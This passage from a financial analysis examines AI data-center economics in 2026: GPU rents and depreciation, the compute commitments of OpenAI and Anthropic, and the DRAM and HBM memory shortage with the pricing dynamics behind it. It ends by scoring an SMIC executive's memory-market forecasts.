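The date a server goes into service matters even more. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from over $7 in early 2024 to $2.74 in October 2026, or very roughly 30% a year. If B200 rents fall at that rate from $8.92, a server installed now will earn about $1.1 million after running costs over six years. If an identical server is installed after rents have halved, and rents keep falling by 30% a year, it would earn about $393,000 after running costs in four years, and in the fifth its rent would barely cover those costs. Its owner would lose more than $100,000 of the purchase price, before financing costs, even if customers rented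 the server 80% of the time throughout. Server prices might also fall, but that would help only owners who had not yet bought.

### Revenue against obligations

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

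OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its closest equivalent to Anthropic's total is a plan that includes spending it has not yet signed for. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In February it had told investors about $600 billion, though that figure may have covered fewer kinds of spending. In the July presentation, OpenAI also projected that revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which would require growth of 77% a year.

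The hyperscalers have far larger incomes. By Fitzgerald's count, the four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They have given no figures for 2027, but have said, for example, that spending will "accelerate" or "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

The four and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by the end of October, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases that had not yet started made up $1.3 trillion of this, and some run for 30 years. Most of the rest is purchase commitments, which *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines as signed promises to pay for things not yet delivered. These commitments stay off a company's balance sheet until delivery. Companies count them differently, and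 some of the money is not for data centers.

| Company | Obligation | Yearly revenue at latest pace | Years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $856 billion, planned for 2026–2030 | $50 billion | 17 |
| Anthropic | $895 billion, committed | $68 billion | 13 |
| Alphabet | $1,076 billion, committed | About $500 billion | 2 |

The last column assumes that revenue stops growing, which makes OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than they are. If Anthropic had to pay its $895 billion over five years, revenue growth of about 34% a year would cover the payments but leave nothing for other costs. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The two developers' revenues are also not fully comparable. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

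The totals also overlap. When an AI developer commits to renting computing power and a cloud company orders chips to supply it, the same expected demand appears in both companies' obligations. If the developer doesn't get the customers it expects, both companies may struggle to meet those obligations.

### Whose money is paying now?

Customers pay for nearly all of Anthropic's computing, but not OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its $17.5 billion of operating expenses in the third quarter. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to 金融界, so its revenue covered about 48% of its costs. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a larger operating loss of $13.5 billion. The smaller figure matches OpenAI's adjusted profit margin, so it probably leaves out some expenses, such as stock-based pay.

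A data center that OpenAI rents can therefore be full even though OpenAI's customers cover only half of its spending. The landlord still gets its rent, but investors have to keep supplying the other half. Some of Anthropic's customers are startups that may also be paying with their investors' money, and Anthropic's accounts would show those payments as ordinary revenue.

Investors became more hesitant about OpenAI in the fall. Its annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year, and another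 $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money soon. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last about three years at the 2026 rate, but some of OpenAI's computing contracts run much longer.

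### How a slowdown could empty data centers

Data center owners expect a large part of their future income to come from a few customers. 鲍 and 张 list OpenAI's largest contracts in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*. OpenAI has agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon's cloud arm over eight years and an additional $250 billion with Microsoft's. It has also contracted for 6 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, most of it still in development.

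Oracle has less cash to fall back on than Amazon or Microsoft. Its customers have signed contracts for $638 billion of services it has not yet provided, but it has to build much of the capacity first. Oracle expected net capital spending of about $70 billion in its 2027 financial year and planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about $104 billion of such orders at the end of June and was spending more cash than it took in. If a customer as large as OpenAI delayed its payments, Oracle or CoreWeave would still owe the money it had borrowed to serve that customer.

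Suppliers are also financing their own customers. In February, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that Nvidia was investing $30 billion in it and Amazon $50 billion. Amazon's investment is more than a third of what OpenAI agreed to spend with Amazon's cloud arm. In August, Nvidia agreed to spend up to $105 billion to support a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Oracle plans to use supplier financing and advance payments from customers to reduce its upfront payments on projects, IT之家 reported.

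Demand can still be real under these arrangements. Nvidia may know more than a bank about how useful its chips will be, and OpenAI's customers do use them. But when a supplier funds its customers' purchases, a slump reduces both its sales and the value of its investments. The supplier may then have less money to offer when its customers need it most. Sales made this way are also weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers who pay with their own profits.

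Some neoclouds add to the risk by borrowing against their chips, as CoreWeave did as early as 2023. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can seize and sell the chips. Suppose a lender provides $350,000 toward the $500,000 server, and the owner repays $70,000 a year. If the server's resale value falls by 40% a year, it is worth $300,000 after one year, slightly more than the $280,000 still owed. After two years it is worth $180,000, and the owner owes $210,000. If the tenant leaves at that point and the owner stops paying, the lender loses money as well as the owner. If several lenders sell similar chips at once, prices fall further, leaving other loans without enough collateral.

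But a bankrupt owner's chips would not necessarily sit idle. The server in the example covers its running costs at any rent above about $1.07 an hour, so a new owner would have a reason to keep it running, much as buyers used the cheap fiber left over from the telecom crash. Unfinished data centers are more vulnerable, because lenders who had just lost money would be slow to pay for the chips. Finished centers would empty only if AI developers used them less, which could happen if investors stopped covering the gap between what customers pay and what the computing costs.

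### The dispute over how long chips keep their value

A company that expects its servers to last longer reports higher profits at first, because it spreads their cost over more years. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, including up to $33 billion on servers and networking equipment. Alphabet assumes this equipment will last six years, which makes the expense about $5.6 billion a year. If it assumed three years, the expense would be about $11.1 billion a year. Alphabet pays the same amount either way, but for this one quarter's purchases, the longer assumed life raises its reported profits by $5.6 billion a year for the first three years.

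Michael Burry, an investor made famous by *The Big Short*, thinks big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimates that the largest ones will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, Rajgopal reports. Nvidia's frequent new models support his argument, as does Amazon's decision to shorten the accounting life of some of its servers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. There is also good evidence that the chips keep working. Zeoli describes a group of 27,756 Nvidia V100s that Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, ran for five and a half years at over 80% utilization. Only 0.4% of them ever had a memory error that error correction could not repair. Zeoli traces the common claim that 9% of AI chips fail each year to a Meta paper that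 counted job interruptions, most of which engineers can fix by restarting the machine.

Working chips also have to earn money. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, uses the prices that customers pay for older chips to argue that Burry was wrong. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour for it in October. That is well above the $1.07 that covers running costs in the example, and an H100 server uses less electricity than a B200 server. A strict three-year life therefore looks too short.

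But this evidence comes from a shortage. Customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones, and they may stop once new chips are easy to rent. Anthropic's possible departure from about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX would be a better test, because another customer would have to want them. Rajgopal similarly argues that chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right, and that neither working chips nor correct accounting would prove that the investment earns enough.

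Six years is a reasonable estimate of how long a chip can run. The bigger problem, which Zeoli points to, is that chips earn most of their money early while companies charge the same depreciation every year. In the example of a server installed now, the owner earns about $440,000 after running costs in the first year and $24,000 in the sixth. With a six-year life, depreciation is $83,000 a year, so the server shows very high profits at first and a loss in each of its last two years. A company that keeps buying more servers each year can hide this for a long time, because the profits on new servers outweigh the losses on old ones. The losses would become visible when it stopped expanding.

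### The sell-off of early December

For years, technology shares often rose on hopes of future profits, and investors sometimes saw heavy spending as a sign of confidence in AI. By early December, investors cared more about when the spending would pay off, according to 环球时报's *“钱”途未卜？OpenAI增长卡壳引恐慌* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

News of OpenAI's flat revenue set off a sharp fall in stocks on December 4. Nvidia lost 7.8% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4%, 环球时报 reported, while CoreWeave lost 12%. Investors also sold shares in memory makers, energy companies and the contractors that build data centers. The investor Steve Eisman warned that customers can easily switch between AI models, which makes it hard for developers to keep prices up. He was more worried that OpenAI or Anthropic might struggle to meet its infrastructure commitments, which he said could cause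 damage throughout the AI supply chain.

Eisman's concern is much the same as the chain of obligations described above, but the fall in share prices doesn't show that what he fears has begun. Nvidia's chief executive had faced hostile questions in the Senate the day before, and analysts were warning of higher interest rates. Alphabet's shares also fell by almost 13% in one day in October, although revenue at its cloud business had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that investors were worried about slow growth in its search business. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and Alphabet's fell even though demand for its data centers was rising.

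### Why the data centers may pay

AI revenue is growing fast enough that the obligations may be affordable. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48% in the year to the third quarter, and the company's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in each of 2027 and 2028, which would almost double that business's revenue in two years.

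The developers' finances are also better than their total losses suggest. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by about $3.3 billion in the third quarter, while its operating loss rose by only $0.8 billion. If this continued, revenue would eventually cover its costs. Anthropic already makes a profit, excluding pay in shares and charges for a $2 billion donation program. Its adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because it was renting computing power on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones. It made its huge commitments partly to replace that capacity. Long contracts make each unit of computing cheaper if demand holds up, though they are a risk if it doesn't.

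A bad quarter for one developer doesn't necessarily mean a bad quarter for the industry, because customers who leave OpenAI for Google or Anthropic still need chips to run their work. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6.2 had 5.9% of developers' spending on access to AI models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Forlini adds that Google's new model was gaining market share. Oracle is more exposed because it is building capacity for OpenAI in particular, but another developer could rent much of that capacity if OpenAI gave it up.

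New uses could also help data centers pay for themselves. OpenAI's enterprise business doubled in the third quarter, and its advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Advertising is still only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, but the company has room to sell more of it, with more than 100 million paying users and many more free ones. Meta says its Muse models are expensive to run, and expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would make more uses profitable, although each task would need fewer chips.

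The largest builders can also survive a mistake that would bankrupt a neocloud. The four hyperscalers together had $62.4 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the year to September. That was 70% less than a year earlier, and free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter. They can't keep raising their spending at this pace without borrowing more. But they have large businesses outside AI, and they could slow their orders and keep using the chips they own. Meta doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, so its advertising and other services have to earn enough to pay for its data centers.

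## Why did AI demand cause a memory shortage, and was it a crisis?

AI servers used memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers, and the few companies that make it could not expand fast enough to supply both. Most buyers cannot do without memory, so by the third quarter of 2026 they had bid the average price of DRAM up to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Double ordering and hoarding probably made the rise steeper. Makers of cheap phones had good reason to call the shortage a crisis, but memory makers took in almost five times as much revenue from DRAM while selling only slightly more of it.

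### How AI servers took the supply

An AI server uses HBM beside each AI processor and a larger pool of ordinary DRAM for its general-purpose processors. It can have 2 terabytes of memory, according to Caixin's *Memory Shortage Creates Space for China’s Lesser-Known Chipmakers* (2025). That equals the memory of 128 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Caixin also cites a TrendForce forecast that servers would use 66% of all DRAM in 2026, up from 46% in 2024.

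If that forecast was about right, the share left for phones, computers, cars and everything else fell from 54% to 34% in two years. Total output would have had to grow by 59% in that time to keep their supply from falling. But the research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM shipments rose by only about 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Other users therefore almost certainly got less memory than before.

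HBM makes the shortage worse because it needs more silicon for each bit. Each chip in an HBM stack needs room for connections to the chips above and below it, and one bad chip can spoil a whole stack. Micron, an American memory maker, told investors in 2024 that the HBM of the time took about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM, to make the same number of bits. It expected a higher ratio for the next generation, HBM4, which is now shipping. At three to one, a factory that makes 100 units of ordinary DRAM and moves 15% of its wafers to HBM ends up with 85 units of ordinary DRAM and 5 of HBM, a tenth less total output from the same number of wafers.

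By late 2026, though, HBM probably no longer brought in the most revenue per wafer. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost about $52 in October, or $3.25 per gigabit, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If a wafer holds three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM4, a DDR5 wafer brings in roughly two to three times as much revenue. DDR5 is also cheaper to package.

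By then, demand for ordinary server memory had also become a cause of the shortage. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that North American cloud companies signed multi-year supply agreements and then ordered more server memory modules on top of them. TrendForce considers those additional orders the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. Memory makers are also prioritizing servers over PCs. South Korean companies will probably make at least 20% less DRAM for PCs in 2027 than in 2026, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026).

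Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, and Micron had 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, so buyers have few other suppliers. New production takes at least 18 months to start, so the three companies could not respond quickly when orders surged in late 2025.

AI demand was one of several causes of the shortage. Caixin traces the price rise to production cuts that the largest makers introduced after expanding too much. Prices were already recovering in the second quarter of 2025, before American data center companies began to scramble for memory late in the third quarter. At that time, many buyers also feared that makers would stop producing DDR4, the older generation of memory.

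### Why more wafers don't quickly mean more HBM

As Zhao argued in February, the steps after wafer production limit HBM output more than wafer supply does. In the transcript from 業績會第一現場, he says that testing becomes slow once several chips are stacked. In Dolphin Research's account, he adds that packaging and testing would still be the bottleneck even if every wafer went to AI.

Stacking also compounds small defect rates. If each chip in a 12-chip stack has a 99% chance of surviving the process, the whole stack has an 89% chance. At 98% per chip, the stack's chance drops to 78%. A new manufacturer with slightly worse yields can therefore lose twice as many stacks as an established one.

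A new factory's chips must then pass qualification, in which customers test them before buying. HBM shares a package with an AI processor that may cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a faulty stack can ruin the package, so customers have good reason to test HBM for a long time. Zhao thought the companies that had started on HBM early would therefore keep their lead. He expected new factories to help makers of toys and cheap phones first, because those makers risk much less if a chip is faulty.

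This argument is weaker for the ordinary DRAM in AI servers, which needs qualification but not the slow stacking process. Once cloud companies have approved a new factory, they can buy its ordinary DRAM and leave phone makers no better off. The additional orders in the third quarter were for this kind of memory.

### Why a 5% shortfall can double the price

Zhao's rule of thumb from November 2025 is that a 5% shortfall can double the price of memory. In 業績會第一現場's *SMIC 2025 Q3 Earnings Live Broadcast*, also a machine-made transcript, he says that a 5% surplus halves it. He attributes the rule to an analysis he once did but does not explain the method. He thought the market was at least 5% short at the time and expected high prices to last for many years.

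Suppose phone makers want memory for 100 phones but can get enough for only 95. Phones need memory, and no other part can replace it, so five phones won't be built. Each maker would rather pay more than cut its own production, so the price rises until someone gives up. If memory is a small part of a phone's cost, the price can rise a long way before that happens. Zhao's rule implies a price elasticity of demand of about -0.07, meaning a 10% rise in price reduces the amount people buy by only 0.7%.

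AI companies can bear the increase much more easily than computer makers can. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory uses eight of the DDR5 chips that cost $52 in October, or $416 worth. The price has more than doubled since the end of 2025, so the laptop maker has to cover at least $208 more on a product that might sell for $800. An AI server with 2 terabytes needs 1,024 of these chips, which cost about $53,000 in total, or $27,000 more than before. At December's rents, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips would earn the extra $27,000 in about three weeks.

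Counterpoint's figures allow a rough check of Zhao's rule. Revenue rose by 369% and shipments by about 4%, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Under the rule, that implies a shortage of about 10%. That is believable, but nobody has measured the shortage independently, so this does not prove the rule.

The rule also works better over a few months than over years, because buyers adapt. By December, PC and phone makers were approaching the limit of what they could pay, according to Evertiq. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reported that some Chinese companies had put off buying because memory was too expensive. TrendForce expects device makers to put less storage in each product, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026).

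### How orders exaggerate a shortage

Duplicate orders can make a small shortage look enormous, as in Zhao's example of a traveler who asks three airlines for one seat. Suppose buyers need 105 units of memory and suppliers can make 100. Nervous buyers add 10% to their orders. Half of them then place the full order with each of two suppliers, planning to cancel the slower one. Distributors order 10 more units, hoping to resell them later at a higher price.

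| Stage | Units ordered |
|---|---|
| Real need | 105 |
| With 10% added for safety | 115.5 |
| With half the buyers ordering twice | 173 |
| With distributors' orders | 183 |

Suppliers are only 5 units short of what buyers need, but orders exceed supply by 83 units. Suppliers can fill only 55% of the orders, which makes the panic worse. A buyer that needs 10 units and expects to get 55% of its order will order 18 next time.

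The process also runs in reverse. If supply rises to 105, buyers can get what they need and cancel their duplicate orders, and distributors stop hoarding. Orders drop 43%, from 183 to 105, even though buyers need as much memory as before. Orders then fall below 105 for a while as buyers and distributors run down their stocks. A supplier that had built a factory to meet orders of 183 would be left with capacity it couldn't use.

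*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, explains the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more than sales and the swings grow further from the final customer. One cause is rationing. If a supplier shares out scarce goods in proportion to orders, each buyer has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Other causes are forecasts based on customers' orders, bulk ordering and price changes. Their companion article describes DRAM shortages in the 1980s, when orders shot up because buyers expected a shortage and not because they were using more memory.

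Hoarding can also make the real shortage worse. If distributors hold back 5 of the 100 units, device makers have to share 95, and their shortfall doubles from 5 units to 10. By Zhao's rule, the price would then rise almost fourfold instead of doubling. The middlemen's stocks that Zhao described in February may have had this effect.

It is hard to tell how much of the demand in 2026 was double ordering. Long waits gave buyers a motive, and phone makers faced delivery times of 26 to 39 weeks for one common type of memory in late 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Shortage Reportedly Triggers Order Caution from Smartphone Clients, Pressuring SMIC* (2025). But cloud companies now buy much of their memory under long-term agreements, which cost more to cancel than ordinary orders. Double ordering is therefore more likely among small buyers and traders than in contracts for AI servers.

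### Prices up to December 2026

Memory makers and large buyers negotiate contract prices monthly or quarterly. By TrendForce's estimates in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, reaching about 2.5 times their level six months earlier. TrendForce now expects fourth-quarter rises of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM, and 15% to 20% when HBM is included. Price rises are slowing partly because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half the memory that customers buy.

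Prices had begun to fall on the spot market, where buyers make smaller purchases for immediate delivery. *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) reported that suppliers were cutting prices to clear their stock, but buyers were waiting for further cuts. The late November figures in the table come from *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026).

| DRAM chip | Market | Price | Latest change | Reported by |
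|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, 16 gigabits | Contract, October | $52.00 | Up 4% in a month | Eastmoney |
| DDR5, 16 gigabits | Spot, late November | $60.33 | Down 0.7% since the previous quote | 권 |
| DDR4, 8 gigabits | Contract, October | $27.50 | Up 6% in a month | 财联社 |
| DDR4, 8 gigabits | Spot, late November | $42.71 | Down 1% since the previous quote | 권 |

Spot prices could fall a good deal further without pulling contract prices down, because the DDR4 chip still cost 55% more on the spot market than under contract, and the DDR5 chip 16% more. But if traders had been hoarding, the first signs would probably be falling spot prices and sellers with stock to clear.

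Contract prices for PC memory set another record in November, though weak PC demand slowed the increase, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). The same article reports that prices fell for the first time in 23 months for a type of NAND flash (memory that keeps files when the power is off) used in memory cards and USB drives. This type had become so expensive and scarce that customers switched to other kinds.

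*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading makers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM for two or three quarters. This seems to contradict TrendForce, which expects total shipments to grow. Han's sources may be describing the supply left for smaller customers after the makers fill their long-term contracts.

### Who gained

Counterpoint's growth rate implies that DRAM makers' revenue was a little over $40 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they took in about $150 billion more for 4% more memory. The extra memory can't have cost nearly that much to make, so most of the increase must have been profit. For comparison, the four hyperscalers' capital spending in the same quarter was about $210 billion.

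SK Hynix gained the most ground of the three large makers, with DRAM revenue up 43% in one quarter. Some small Taiwanese companies did even better by making the older types of memory that the large makers were abandoning, with revenue up 60% at Nanya and 49% at Winbond. SMIC benefited similarly. In November 2025, Zhao described the neglected market for specialized memory as a big opportunity for smaller suppliers, many of which were SMIC's customers.

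Cloud companies paid much of the cost. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when their total spending would grow by 50%. On those figures, the whole increase would go to memory. For every $100 the companies spent in 2026, their spending on everything else, such as processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from $53 that year to $48 in 2027.

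Those shares look too high. At Alphabet, all servers and networking equipment make up only about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure. TrendForce has also lowered its forecast for memory revenue since August. But even a much smaller share would mean the spending totals overstate how quickly companies are adding data centers, because part of the increase pays for the same memory at a higher price.

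### Who was hurt

Phone makers had to choose between raising prices and accepting lower profits. The Chinese company Xiaomi launched a phone in October 2025 that cost up to 400 yuan ($57) more than the previous model with the same features, and its founder complained publicly about memory costs. At the end of 2025, the industry still expected phone makers to avoid a severe shortage, according to Caixin.

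Forecasts for phone shipments soon got much worse. In November 2025, the research firm IDC expected shipments to fall by 0.9% in 2026. It changed this to 12.9% in February and 16.7% in August, according to *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). An AI model wrote that report, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are right, the cut amounts to roughly 200 million phones, in a market of about 1.25 billion a year. IDC also expected phones under $100 to become permanently uneconomical to make. That category covers 171 million devices, bought by the people who can least afford to pay more.

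Shop prices for computer memory were also still rising. In Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district, the price of a pair of 64-gigabyte DDR5 modules rose to 550,000 yen in early November (佐藤, 2026, *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少*), which is more than many complete laptops cost.

The shortage also hurt demand for chips that were not scarce. A phone maker that can get memory for only 95 of every 100 phones does not need screens, power chips or camera sensors for the other five. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in November 2025 that SMIC's customers were holding back orders for the first quarter because nobody knew how much memory would be available. Zhao told analysts that companies were stocking up on finished devices while cutting their stocks of incomplete sets of parts.

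SMIC's customers also wanted other chips to become cheaper. If memory adds $20 to the cost of a phone and the phone maker can't raise the retail price, it will try to recover the $20 from its other suppliers. Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Minutes)* (2025) includes Zhao's warning that this pressure would make competition among foundries fiercer.

The evidence from SMIC's own sales is mixed. Phones' share of its revenue fell from 25.2% to 21.5% in the third quarter of 2025, but Zhao said this was partly because SMIC had delayed some phone chips, with the customers' agreement, so it could make more urgent chips. By February, prices for many standard chips had steadied or risen despite weaker orders for cheap devices, because SMIC and its rivals had moved capacity to other products. SMIC won back some of the lost orders by agreeing on a price and sharing the risk of unsold stock.

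### Was it a crisis?

The shortage was a crisis for makers of the cheapest phones. They had no substitute for memory, could no longer buy it at a price that left them a profit, and could do almost nothing about it. Small computer makers and people who needed a cheap phone or laptop also had good reason to call it a crisis.

"Crisis" is a poor description of what happened to the industry as a whole. Total DRAM shipments grew slightly, so the shortage was mainly about which buyers got the memory. Those that could earn the most from it outbid the rest, and the extra money went to the memory makers. In earlier memory crises, the word usually meant the makers' losses when prices collapsed. AI companies paid far more for memory, but they did not have to stop building for lack of it.

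"Crisis mode" is probably a loose translation of Zhao's remark about anxious buyers, but it fairly describes how customers behaved in early 2026. By December, many had calmed down enough to wait for lower prices.

### The expansion and the risk of a glut

All the main memory makers are expanding. Samsung has announced about $305 billion of investment over five years, including a new memory line due to start production in 2028. SK Hynix has been bringing a new factory, M15X, into production. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new factory in Idaho would start producing wafers in mid-2027.

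China's largest memory makers are growing too. CXMT, the country's only mass producer of DRAM, is building a third factory and has begun selling DDR5. Caixin reported an estimate that CXMT had 4.5% of the DRAM market in 2025. The companies Evertiq names earned about 90% of third-quarter DRAM revenue, and CXMT probably earned most of the rest. YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND flash in the second quarter of 2026, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix. US export controls raise both companies' costs and limit the machines they can buy, but high memory prices make expensive production worthwhile.

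Zhao's rule applies to oversupply as well as shortages, which explains why the large makers are wary of expanding too far. If demand is 100 units and the market is 5% short, they sell 95 units at twice the normal price, for revenue of 190. If the market is 5% oversupplied, they sell 105 units at half the normal price, for revenue of about 53. Adding those ten units of supply would therefore cut their revenue by 72%.

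A large maker can cause much of this damage to itself. Suppose a maker with 30% of a balanced market raises its output by 10%. This adds 3% to world supply, the price falls by about a third, and the maker's revenue falls by 27%. For a maker with 4.5% of the market, the same 10% expansion lowers the price by only 6%, and its revenue grows by 3%. Newcomers such as CXMT therefore have more reason to expand than the dominant makers. The large makers expand anyway, because demand is growing and they would otherwise lose customers to rivals that expand.

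NAND flash is already close to a glut. TrendForce expects output to grow by 25% to 30% in 2027. It expects contract prices to fall slightly in the first quarter, and prices for every type of NAND to fall from the second. Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for 2027 by more than North American companies have added. According to 권, the Chinese companies have plenty of memory in stock, their AI services are taking longer than expected to make money, and they can't get enough AI processors. Without processors, they can't build the AI servers that would use more memory.

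The same companies also cut orders for server DRAM, but North American buyers quickly took the supply they gave up. TrendForce therefore expects DRAM to stay short in 2027, with prices rising more slowly each quarter and possibly leveling off in the second half. This makes the DRAM market more dependent on the spending plans of a few American companies. Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan played down one part of that risk in November, saying that neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market.

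Long-term contracts give memory makers some protection. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under such contracts, and says nearly all its output through 2029 is sold, counting contracts still under negotiation. But a price ceiling protects only the buyer, so to be safe in a glut, makers need contracts that set minimum prices or quantities, and customers that can still afford to honor them. If AI developers and cloud companies are counting on the same users, even their signed contracts add up to more memory than those users need.

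Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by a year or more. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese seller of memory modules, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and sees little chance of supply matching demand before late 2028. Both companies sell memory and benefit when customers believe it will stay scarce, so TrendForce's forecast deserves somewhat more weight. If that forecast is right, Samsung's new line will start production in the year that prices begin to fall.

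## Did Zhao's February forecasts come true?

Zhao was right about memory for AI and probably right about SMIC's own growth, but wrong about phones and computers. He thought cheaper devices might start to recover in the third quarter of 2026. Instead, phone and PC shipments fell by about a fifth that quarter, and memory prices kept rising. AI orders grew faster than he had expected, and in November he rejected the idea of a bubble.

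| February forecast | Due | Record by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memory stays short | Several years | Still short | Right so far |
| Memory for phones and PCs eases | Nine months to a year, perhaps from the third quarter | Prices still rising, but more slowly | Wrong about the third quarter, probably wrong overall |
| Distributors then release hoarded memory | When supply grows and prices peak | Slightly lower spot prices in late November | Little sign of it |
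| Cheap phones recover, with total phone and PC output little changed | Third quarter for phones, end of 2027 for the total | Shipments down by about a fifth | Wrong |
| SMIC grows faster than its peers | 2026 | Revenue up nearly 30% | Probably right |

Zhao's remark about data centers is not in the table because he made no testable prediction about them.

### AI memory is still short

Ten months is too little time to test a forecast of "several years", but events so far fit it. In July, TrendForce described DRAM as in extremely short supply, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). Server memory was still in short supply in the fourth quarter. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, attributes this to scarce components, limited packaging and testing capacity, and wafer lines that could not easily switch products. Zhao also emphasized packaging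 and testing in February, but he was referring to HBM, while 蘇 describes ordinary server memory.

In November, Zhao said memory supply and demand should balance between the middle and end of 2028, about two and a half years after his original forecast. Other forecasters expect prices to keep rising for at least part of 2027. TrendForce's quarterly estimates, reported by EconoTimes, imply that general-purpose DRAM will cost 8% to 31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, which could mean the market balances a year earlier than Zhao thinks.

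### Why consumer memory did not ease

Zhao's forecast relied on new memory factories supplying phone and computer makers first, and on distributors then selling their stocks.

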